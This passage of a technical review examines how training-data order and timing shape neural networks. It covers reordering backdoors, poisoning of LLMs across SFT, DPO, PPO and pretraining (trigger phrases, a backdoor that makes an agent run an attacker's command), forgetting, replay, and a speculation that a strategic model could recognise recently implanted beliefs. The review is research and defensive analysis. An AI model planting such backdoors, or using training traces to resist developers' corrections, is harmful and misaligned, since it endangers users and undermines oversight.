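| Altered images and labels | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 99.6 ± 0.2% | 99.7 ± 0.4% |
| Flag, white-box | 91 ± 13% | 77 ± 17% | 69 ± 21% |
| Flag, black-box | 56 ± 20% | 49 ± 23% | 68 ± 19% |
| Nine lines, white-box | 34 ± 7% | 25 ± 4% | 22 ± 4% |
| Nine lines, black-box | 18 ± 4% | 17 ± 5% | 16 ± 4% |

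The summary figures of 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box attacker come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the black-box attacker reached only 56%, and with batches of 128 the two attackers did about equally well. The large standard deviations mean the attack worked much better for some target classes than for others.

The choice of trigger matters even more. The nine-line trigger never worked more than 34% of the time, although it changes the image about as much as the flag does. Backdoors planted by altering the data work almost every time, so the claim that reordering can introduce "arbitrary behaviors" is too strong. The flag also causes errors the attacker didn't choose. In the black-box attack with batches of 32, it made the network misclassify 79% of images but produced the target label on only 56%.

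Still, a trigger that works half the time could be a serious problem, and routine testing would probably miss it. With batches of 32, the white-box flag attack left accuracy on clean images at 78%, compared with 80% for ordinary training. Shumailov and colleagues also report a backdoor in a small text classifier, triggered by commas.

### Are the backdoors due to order alone?

Shumailov and colleagues classify their backdoor method as batch replacement, which is more accurate than their other description of it as changing only the order of genuine data. The attacker uses whichever genuine examples match best, so some appear more often than they would in an ordinary epoch.

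The change in exposure is tiny, though. Ten batches of 32 contain 320 images, and the network has already processed 500,000 in its ten ordinary epochs. The effect seems to depend on which images come last and which ones share a batch. An attacker might get a similar result under the strict definition by holding suitable images back until the end of the final epoch. This would be harder, because the attacker would have to set images aside before knowing the final parameters and place all the rejected ones elsewhere in the order. No test of this version seems to have been published.

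The attack batches also come at the end of training, so the results don't show how long such a backdoor would survive further training on ordinary data.

### Couldn't the attacker just change the data?

The attacker in these experiments has code running throughout training and replaces every batch the loader supplies. The blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023) objects that someone with enough access to reorder the data should also be able to alter it.

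One reader replied with a counterexample in which a contributor to a software project submits a harmless-looking change that fixes the random seed, supposedly to make training reproducible. The reader added that a developer can detect altered data by comparing it with the original, while a bad order is very hard to find afterwards. Another reader doubted this, because many developers monitor accuracy from batch to batch and might notice strange variation.

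Some systems also let people read or schedule data but not change it. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) note in *BadSampler* that their sampling attack needs only read permission, which usually takes less privilege than write permission. The code for *Game of Threads*, an attack on networks that several threads train at once, includes a version for Intel SGX, a hardware feature that shields a program's memory from the operating system. The operating system can't edit the shielded data, but it still controls when each thread runs.

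These replies show that order-only access is realistic, but not all of them fit the 2021 attack. Gradient matching needs an order that adapts to the network's current parameters, whereas a seed fixes the order before training starts. A seed is also astronomically unlikely to produce an epoch sorted by loss, and an attacker who tried many seeds would find only random-looking orders.

### What later studies found

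An attacker with a modest aim, such as making a model less fair, may need only a random-looking order. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. They then took the final batches of the least fair epoch from one run and used them to continue training 1,000 saved networks from other runs. The networks became similarly unfair, whatever their earlier training. An attacker could therefore search for a harmful order on a private copy of a network and expect it to work on someone else's, if both use the same data.

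The researchers also designed harmful orders directly. They fixed the mix of groups in the last part of an epoch and moved the surplus examples to the start, so the network still saw every example once. In one order, the last part contained three low-income women for every high-income woman. One epoch in this order made already trained networks less fair, even when the experiment included standard methods to reduce bias, and overall performance hardly changed. More extreme mixes shifted accuracy between groups further but noticeably reduced overall accuracy.

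Compared with the backdoors, this is better evidence that order alone can produce a specific change chosen by an attacker. The effect relies on recency, so another epoch in random order would probably undo much of it. A shift in accuracy between groups is also a much simpler target than a hidden response to a trigger.

Later attempts to cause general damage have had smaller effects than those in the original study. Liu and colleagues tested the 2021 ordering attack in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server combines their updates. With at most 10% of the clients under the attacker's control, ordering reduced accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points on three combinations of model and dataset. Their own attack, which repeatedly samples genuine examples that the model finds hard, reduced it by 9 to 19 points. They describe this as changing the order of clean data, but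 it replaces some examples with repeats of others. The honest clients dilute both attacks, and the learning rate was only 0.001, so the small effect of ordering doesn't contradict the near-total failures in 2021. The results do suggest that controlling how often examples appear helps an attacker considerably more than controlling their order.

A more recent attack tries to disable parts of the network permanently. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, no gradient passes through it and the unit may never recover. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) assume a white-box attacker who builds the start of the training sequence one example at a time. At each position, the attacker tries the unused examples from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one whose update leaves the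 lowest sum of weights in a chosen layer.

They put 100 of these examples ahead of the other 59,900 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for ordinary training. The gap was already 0.90 points after the first epoch, and the network kept learning but didn't catch up by the fifth. Each condition was run only once, and 50 ordered examples left a smaller final gap than 20 did, so part of the 0.89-point loss could be noise.

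Li and colleagues did far more damage by adding data. They added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, which made the dataset 0.33% larger. Even though the learner shuffled everything, accuracy after five epochs was about 86–88% in most cases, a loss of roughly nine points.

### Has anyone done this to a large language model?

There doesn't appear to be a published case of a backdoor in a large language model that relies only on genuine data in a chosen order. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varies when added poisoned examples appear in training, so the harmful behaviour comes from the added data. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) is probably the closest case with benign examples. Its fine-tuning attack on a model's refusals becomes much weaker when the examples are shuffled, but it doesn't plant a trigger.

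Pretraining would be a difficult target for the 2021 method. The attacker collects data during the first epoch and reorders it in later ones, but pretraining usually has only one epoch. An attacker could hold back part of the stream and reorder that, but would have fewer examples to choose from at any moment. Gradient matching would also require hundreds of extra gradient calculations for each attack batch on a model with billions of parameters, and somebody would likely notice the extra computation. A smaller surrogate model would need less compute, but it is unclear whether its gradients would be similar enough to the large model's.

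However, Shumailov and colleagues argue that larger datasets help the attacker because they offer more genuine batches to match against. Fine-tuning also removes some obstacles, since it often involves several epochs, smaller batches and far less computation. If a clean-data backdoor is feasible in a language model, researchers would probably find it first in a fine-tuning run.

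## When in training does poisoned data do most harm?

An attacker who can add or alter examples can usually create a stronger backdoor than one who has to imitate poison with genuine data. The attacker may also have some choice of timing. For instance, poisoned web pages end up in pretraining, while a dishonest contractor can reach the fine-tuning data. There doesn't seem to be one moment when poison always does most harm. In the fine-tuning experiments that compare positions directly, poison works best when it is spread evenly through training. A block of poison at the end does about as well only if it is large enough and the learning rate hasn't fallen. What the model trains on after the poison often matters more than the poison's position.

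### How position enters the arithmetic

Suppose a poisoned example adds a small vector $p_t$ to the gradient at step $t$ of plain SGD. After $T$ steps, it has shifted the final parameters by about

$$-\,(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1})\;\eta_t\,p_t$$

where $\eta_s$ and $H_s$ are the learning rate and Hessian at step $s$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Position affects the learning rate $\eta_t$ when the poison arrives, and also $p_t$, which depends on what the model has already learned. The product in front describes how later training shrinks the shift, or occasionally enlarges it.

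In the earlier one-parameter example, the curvature is 1 everywhere. The table shows how far a single push with $p_t = 1$ moves the final parameter in a run of 40 steps.

| Position of the push | Learning rate fixed at 0.1 | Learning rate falling linearly from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 21st step | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Last step | 0.100 | 0.003 |

Poisoned data does by far the most harm at the last step if the learning rate is fixed. If the learning rate falls during training, the poison does the most harm at the 21st step, because later training undoes much of the effect of earlier poison, and the learning rate is too small for later poison to have much effect.

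*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) uses the same chain of derivatives to choose which examples to alter in a linear classifier's data stream. The attacker knew the whole stream and could alter a limited number of examples. Classifiers whose learning rates fell rapidly were more vulnerable. This fits the example, since clean data that arrives once the rate has fallen can't repair much of the damage.

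### Poison first, last or spread out

The most direct test on a language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of poisoned examples, in which a harmful request with the trigger received a harmful answer. They trained the model for one epoch with batches of 32 and a fixed learning rate of 0.00005.

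When they shuffled all the data, attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then put the poison and the matching refusals in one block, either before or after the ordinary instructions. Each arrangement uses the same poisoned dataset, so comparing them isolates the effect of order. The table shows the results for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

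| Placement | Fixed learning rate | Learning rate falling linearly |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most successful | Most successful |
| All last | About as successful with 100 or more poisoned examples | Mostly fails |
| All first | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |

Early poison does poorly mainly because clean training follows it. In a longer test, Souly and colleagues trained the model on poisoned data first and then on ordinary instructions. Attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 examples, however much poison the model had received. That is about 3,100 updates at this batch size, though the paper gives 32,000, which looks like a mistake.

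With only 20 poisoned examples, however, poison at the start of fine-tuning created a backdoor, while poison at the end did not. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that early poison is "mostly ineffective". Perhaps the early poison created only a weak backdoor.

### Why the end isn't always the best place

The falling learning rate is the simplest reason. A block of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals at the end of a 10,000-example run occupies the last 2% of training. If the rate falls linearly to zero, it averages 1% of its starting value there. Poison is also less efficient when the learning rate is constant but lower. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for over 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning-rate setting by a factor of 16.

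A concentrated block also reaches the model in fewer updates. Twenty poisoned examples and 20 refusals fit in two batches of 32. Scattered at random through 10,000 examples, the 20 poisoned ones would land in about 19 batches. In pretraining experiments, the same team found that attacks needed more poison in total when each poisoned batch contained more of it, and suggested that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This could explain why spreading poison out works better than putting it last, but not why 20 examples worked better first than last, since the block takes two updates in either position.

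Souly and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning makes the poisoned behaviour harder to learn. Their results offer some support, since a late attack needed fewer poisoned examples in the 1,000-example runs than in the 10,000-example runs, but they admit they don't have a good explanation.

The optimizer's momentum might also contribute. If these runs used AdamW, most of the effect of the last two gradients would still have been in its running average when training stopped. A block of 100 poisoned examples takes about seven updates, so a larger share of its effect would reach the weights before training ended. But momentum wouldn't explain why the amount of clean data before the poisoned examples matters.

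The figures 20 and 100 are not general thresholds. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a four-billion-parameter model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and near that threshold the outcome depended on the random seed. It can also depend on which poisoned examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets of the same number of poisoned examples gave attack success rates from 3% to 80%. A comparison of two placements could therefore mislead if it used different poisoned examples in each, or only one seed. Souly and colleagues ran each setting five times and reported the median, which reduces the influence of any single seed.

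### Poison in two stages of post-training

Developers often get their SFT and preference data from different suppliers, so an attacker may be able to poison one stage or both. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

The experiment began with SFT on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 showed refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time straight after SFT. Without the trigger, the models almost never complied.

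The next stage was DPO on pairs of replies from a public harmlessness dataset. When this data was clean, attack success fell to near zero at every model size. The attacker could also poison this stage by adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected replies. The table gives results for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Refusals poisoned in SFT | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success after DPO |
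|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the effects of the two stages additive, and describe a "single-attacker illusion" in which each attack looks negligible when tested alone. That overstates the case for DPO, where poisoning 1.5% of pairs gives 92.8% success without any SFT poison. The advantage of splitting a "fixed budget" of 1.5% is also hard to interpret, because the SFT percentage is a share of the 4,500 refusals and the DPO percentage is a share of the preference pairs, so the total number of poisoned examples isn't fixed. Still, the SFT poison does help, and it also made the backdoor appear sooner during DPO.

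The results are more striking with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method. Here, the preference pairs train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and PPO then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. Poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect if SFT was clean, and SFT poison had almost none if the pairs were clean. With both, attack success rose sharply in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even when the attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs. (One caption appears to credit a successful attack to this same model, presumably by mistake.)

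The difference probably arises because DPO trains on stored replies, while PPO can only reinforce replies the model writes itself. A poisoned DPO pair can therefore teach the model to prefer a harmful answer it would never have written. Under PPO, if the model refuses even when the trigger is present, a corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward. Poisoned SFT data teaches the model to write those answers, and the corrupted rewards then stop PPO from training them away.

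### Is the earlier backdoor gone or only dormant?

Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage results don't quite establish their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. In the successful attacks, the preference data was already poisoned, so the backdoor never had to survive a clean stage and then come back.

Their three-stage pipeline is a better test. They poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor didn't return in Llama or in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they poisoned DPO instead of SFT, the backdoor lasted into PPO. So a clean stage in between can prevent a poisoned reward model from reviving an SFT backdoor, at least for a reward-model attack of this strength.

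The strongest combined attacks also assume that one attacker controls both stages, or that two attackers agree on a trigger. When the researchers used a different trigger in each stage, the effects stayed mostly separate and the later poison had the larger effect. A clean reward model scored Llama's replies after DPO at an average of 1.14 with no trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. Two attackers who don't know about each other therefore seem much less dangerous than one who can poison both datasets.

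Data that passes an audit of one training stage may still do harm in the real pipeline. Suppose an auditor tests the SFT data by following it with clean PPO, and tests the preference data by starting from a clean SFT model. Both datasets could pass even though they produce a backdoor together. The auditor would need to test the combination that the developer plans to use, which individual data suppliers usually can't do. The case for joint audits is weaker for DPO, because testing the preference data alone can expose a fairly small amount of poison if the auditor knows or can guess the trigger.

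### Sensitivity to poison over pretraining

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to poison as pretraining goes on. They took three checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a 143,000-batch run, and trained each on the same poison at the same low learning rate. The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three checkpoints reached high attack success after about four fully poisoned batches.

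This measurement isolates the effect of position better than any other available, because the researchers fixed the dose and learning rate and measured success before any further clean training. The amount of clean data the model had already seen made no clear difference. With the original learning rates, which were higher at earlier checkpoints, the number of batches was similar, but results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

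Clean training after the poison did reduce attack success. Starting from the last checkpoint, the team trained on five poisoned batches and then returned to clean data for the rest of the run. Attack success fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. Backdoors that all started near 100% success faded at different speeds, depending on how the attacker had mixed the poison with clean data.

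Poisoning early has one advantage for an attacker: the clean training that follows makes the backdoor less likely to be exposed by accident. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. A little clean training largely fixed this but left much of the backdoor in place.

Timing matters in a similar way for harmless text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages such as invented biographies at different phases of pretraining in six one-billion-parameter models. The models could forget early passages that didn't recur, so the researchers recommend putting sensitive text early in training. But early passages are also followed by more training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the training that follows.

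Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage instead of backdoors. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with poison scattered throughout, and compared them with clean models at matching points in training. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

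$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens. If $a$ is 1, ten times as much poison does ten times as much damage, and if $a$ is 0.5, it does about three times as much. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training. In the smaller models $a$ tended to fall from about 1, and in the larger ones it tended to rise.

Halder and colleagues explain this by two competing effects. Training removes the model's remaining errors on clean data, while the influence of poison builds up in directions where the loss is nearly flat and learning is slow. Applying their exactly solvable model to real language models depends on assumptions that they leave open. Their models also received more poison as training continued, so a change in $a$ doesn't show when a single dose would do most harm. It does mean that the damage measured at one checkpoint may be a poor guide to the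 damage at another.

### What later clean training removes

The amount of clean training after the poison is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor survives, because the content of that training matters so much. Souly and colleagues further trained a poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers, which contradict the language-switching backdoor. About 100 such examples cut attack success to below 30%. In the Llama experiment, bringing a different backdoor's success rate close to zero took up to 100,000 ordinary instructions. The comparison is rough because the models and backdoors differ, but the gap is very large.

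Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data was also well suited to removing the backdoor, because it taught the model to avoid harmful replies, while the backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Other poison has proved harder to remove. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model learned a malicious pattern from poisoned examples of reasoning, and the attack remained effective after three more epochs of training on clean data.

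The clearest case of a backdoor surviving later training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned and scattered at random, and then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, DPO and RL. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With the stronger of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts for the 4-billion-parameter model after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these figures are higher than the single-attempt rate.

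The attack succeeded when the poison stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, but when the poison consisted of example conversations, the final success rate was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but contains nothing that would correct a false belief about which command to use. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

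This backdoor was barely visible at the end of pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Attack success jumped after clean SFT taught it that format, so testing only the pretrained model would have understated the risk.

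## Do models keep what they learned first or last?

Clean training erased some backdoors and left others almost intact, and models retain ordinary knowledge just as unevenly. When new data conflicts with old data, a network usually fits the new data, as in the one-parameter example. But early data can create features that later training barely changes, and some effects of early data appear only after the model has trained on something else.

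### The first demonstrations of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting became a well-known problem in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught arithmetic to a small network. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9). When it was then trained on the "twos" facts, it forgot the ones almost immediately.

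People forget too, but less abruptly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives and then with another, and their memory of the first pairs faded fairly gradually. The network did worse because it stored all its facts in the same weights, so each correction for the twos also changed its answers to the ones.

A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. Early researchers often measured forgetting by "savings", which is how much less training a network needs to relearn material than it needed to learn it the first time. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a study by Hetherington that used this measure. Hetherington's remedy for forgetting was to train the network on many similar items beforehand.

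### When does order cause forgetting in a linear model?

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out the simplest case exactly in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Their model trains on one task until it fits the data perfectly, then moves to the next without access to earlier data. They assume the model has more parameters than any single task needs, and that some setting $w^\star$ fits every task. They define forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks already seen.

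With two parameters and one equation per task, each task's perfect solutions form a line, and all the lines cross at $w^\star$. Training on a task moves the parameters to the nearest point on its line. Suppose the parameters are on one task's line, at distance $d$ from $w^\star$, and the next task's line is at an angle $\theta$ to it. The step shrinks the distance to $d\cos\theta$, and the squared error on the old task rises from zero to

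$$d^2\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

This is zero at 0° and 90° and largest at 45°. Nearly identical tasks and unrelated tasks therefore cause little forgetting, while partly related tasks cause the most. If the two tasks keep alternating, the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks, reaching about 13° after ten rounds, because similar tasks move the parameters towards $w^\star$ slowly.

The same picture shows how order can affect the final error. In one example, 91 tasks have lines one degree apart, from 0° to 90°, and the model starts on the first line at distance 1 from $w^\star$. If it trains on the tasks in order of angle, each step multiplies its distance from $w^\star$ by $\cos 1°$, so it finishes 0.986 away, in a direction from $w^\star$ at right angles to the one it started in. Its average squared error over all the tasks is about 0.49. If the tasks are shuffled, consecutive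 lines are about 30° apart on average, so the steps shrink the distance much more and the final error is practically zero.

Evron and colleagues made forgetting in the sorted sequence even worse by bunching most of the tasks near the first one. As the number of tasks grows, forgetting approaches its maximum, and the model gets nearly everything before the end wrong. The researchers chose the tasks as well as the order, so the result doesn't mean that every dataset has a disastrous order.

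Evron, Levinstein and colleagues later proved, in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), that if the learner sees $T$ such tasks once each in random order, expected forgetting is at most of order $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$, whatever the tasks are. So the tasks that cause almost total forgetting in the bad sequence would cause very little if someone shuffled them, which is a strict order-only change.

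| Order | Forgetting on jointly solvable tasks, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary, each task once | Can approach the maximum |
| Greedy, each task once | Can stay above a fixed level, however many tasks there are |
| Random, each task once | At most $1/\sqrt[4]{T}$ on average |
| Fixed cycle of $T$ tasks, $k$ steps | At most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$; at least $T^2/k$ in the worst case |
| Random with repeats, $k$ steps | At most $1/k$ on average |

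The last rate is recent. The 2022 bound for random order grew with the number of parameters, which made it nearly useless for very large models. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) removed that dependence and reached $1/k$, matching a result that Dereziński and Dong had proved shortly before. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) notes that no continual learning scheme can guarantee a faster rate.

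Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, studied a greedy order, which always picks the next task to be as different as possible from what the model has just learned. This order beat random order on synthetic regression tasks and on image classification. But they also constructed collections of tasks on which a single greedy pass fails catastrophically. Letting the model revisit tasks fixes the problem. A schedule that does well on a developer's test data could therefore still do worse than shuffling on other data.

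All these results assume that one setting of the parameters fits every task. This fails in the one-parameter example, where no value of $\theta$ is best for both sources, and real training data also contains contradictions. Theory for nonlinear networks is much looser. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) gives an upper bound on forgetting that shrinks when the gradients of earlier and later tasks point the same way, which is consistent with the linear results.

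### Why mixing old data back in works

Rehearsal, also called replay, means including some old examples in later training. It works because it changes the solution that training moves toward. In the one-parameter example, training only on source B moves $\theta$ toward 1. If a tenth of the data comes from source A, $\theta$ moves toward 0.9 instead, which is slightly better for A and slightly worse for B. This tradeoff disappears when one solution fits both sources. The mixed loss is then lowest only where both individual losses are lowest, so even a small share of old data eventually leads to a joint solution.

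*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar argument about SFT, which pushes a model to match the distribution of its training data. If that data contains only new behaviour, the best fit gives the old behaviour no weight, even in a model that could represent both. Adding old samples to the data changes the best fit. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe mixing in old samples as adding the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss as a penalty.

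Replay usually shows the model old examples again, so it changes how often the model sees them as well as the order. Interleaving two datasets instead of training on one after the other changes only the order, and the same reasoning applies.

Replay can also help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, mixed generic web text into training on a target dataset while keeping the total number of steps fixed. For instruction following, the best mixture worked as well as having 1.87 times as much target data. The equivalent figures were 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

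Replay doesn't always protect the old skill fully. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a reasoning model that had trained repeatedly on the same solutions. In one stress test, its score fell 72.9 points after further training without replay and 39.6 points with it. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that a fixed dose of replay reduces forgetting overall, but the sources that suffer most without replay generally still suffer most with it. The average could therefore look fine while one vulnerable skill declines.

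Developers who no longer have the old data can sometimes have the model generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a transformer with two million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition on three-digit inputs, one after another. Replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated its forgetting, though the model was very small and the tasks were very simple.

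In RL, forgetting can also stop a model from relearning. Once the model no longer produces any correct answers to a prompt, that prompt gives no reward signal. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports this on a puzzle task, where replay helped the model recover forgotten prompts and kept more prompts useful for training.

### Can a model tell what it learned recently?

A model can keep a trace of when it saw its training data, as well as what the data contained. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, for five epochs each. The data consisted of questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced every name with a made-up alias to remove clues from pretraining. Each alias appeared in only one dataset, and the datasets were otherwise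 alike.

They then asked the final model about the aliases, using a question it hadn't trained on, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for each dataset, which gave six points. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the points lay on a nearly straight line in exact training order. The main axis of the projection came from the difference between the first and last datasets, so those two were expected to be far apart, but this choice of axis didn't determine the order of the middle four. Four separate fine-tuning runs gave roughly parallel lines.

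Averages can line up even if the individual examples overlap heavily, so the researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. They tested each probe on aliases not in its training data.

| Test | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Probe: is this alias from the first dataset or the sixth? | Above 90% |
| The same question after 30 more epochs on all six datasets, mixed | About 63% |
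| Model fine-tuned to report an alias's stage | 79.8% |
| Probe: which stage contained this particular question? | About 60% |

The result for reporting the training stage comes from a separate model trained in two stages, so it only had to answer "A" or "B". It had already been trained on this task with other aliases.

The 63% figure is perhaps the most surprising, because mixed training doesn't favor keeping the datasets apart. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60%. In both cases, accuracy dropped mostly in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly flat. The weaker trace for particular questions disappeared completely.

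It isn't clear what the trace measures. Training the model on one of the old datasets again moved that dataset to the "most recent" end of the line, which suggests that the trace measures recency. But training on a dataset for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it in that direction, and after mixed training all six datasets are equally recent. Most of the signal the probes detected remained after the researchers controlled for 13 simple statistics of the activations and the model's confidence.

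These results don't show that models use the signal in normal operation, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge. A probe is an outside classifier, and the model reported training stages only after the researchers had fine-tuned it to do so. They speculate that a strategic model might use the signal to recognize beliefs that developers had recently implanted, but they don't test this. They studied only fine-tuning, on rather artificial data, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

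### What early data can do

Good data later in training can't always make up for bad data earlier. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto described "critical learning periods" in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones, giving every network the same amount of training on the sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the network never became as accurate as one trained only on sharp photographs. Starting with upside-down photographs did no lasting harm, presumably because they contain the same fine detail. These experiments alter the images, so they don't isolate the effect of order.

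Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a model keeps a skill better if it sees relevant data early. They pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on web text, mixing in music text in some runs. They then post-trained it on music text and fine-tuned it on chemistry, which made it forget some of the music.

Post-training continued until the music loss stopped improving. By then, all the models had nearly the same music loss, regardless of how much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less. Testing the models only right after post-training would have missed this difference.

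Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment with a single pass over the music text, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the music loss worse right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. They describe the best split as lying between the extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as the early share rose. A compromise therefore seems best only if the model should perform well both before and after the chemistry stage. Moving the text earlier also put it in a different training stage, so order isn't the only possible cause.

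Their explanation comes from a two-layer linear network. The strength of each feature is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other, and each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. A feature that starts at zero therefore stays there. If pretraining includes some music, the network develops features that only music uses, which later training on chemistry doesn't change. Without early music, post-training on music has to change features that other tasks share, and the chemistry stage reverses those changes. The contrast is probably weaker in real networks, where features are rarely at exactly zero and post-training can presumably strengthen weak ones.

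Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found that early data can also help straight away. They pretrained one-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a specialized dataset of 300 million tokens, and then fine-tuned them on that dataset. These models' best loss on held-out specialized text was 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry than that of models given the specialized data only in fine-tuning. Their performance on general text also declined less.

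At a 5% share, the specialized data is repeated about 33 times in pretraining, so this experiment changes how often the model trains on that data as well as when. But the comparison models could repeat the data in fine-tuning for as long as it helped, and they began to overfit after roughly five epochs. Mixing the specialized data with general text seems to allow far more repetitions before a model overfits. Adding 10% general text to fine-tuning helped the comparison models but didn't close the gap.

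Introducing data earlier wasn't always better. With only 30 million tokens of music, adding them in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than including them from the start, because the longer schedule repeated them too often.

### Recovery before the data returns

A model's loss on a document can start to fall before the document comes round again, which recency alone doesn't explain. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles. They went through the articles five times in the same order, taking ten gradient steps on each. In the second pass, the loss on the first article rose until around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came back, the model had undone more than half of its forgetting.

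The model never processed two articles together, so it couldn't have learned their sequence from the text. The effect disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the articles for each pass. It was much stronger in a model with 410 million parameters than in one with 160 million, and stronger still in larger models.

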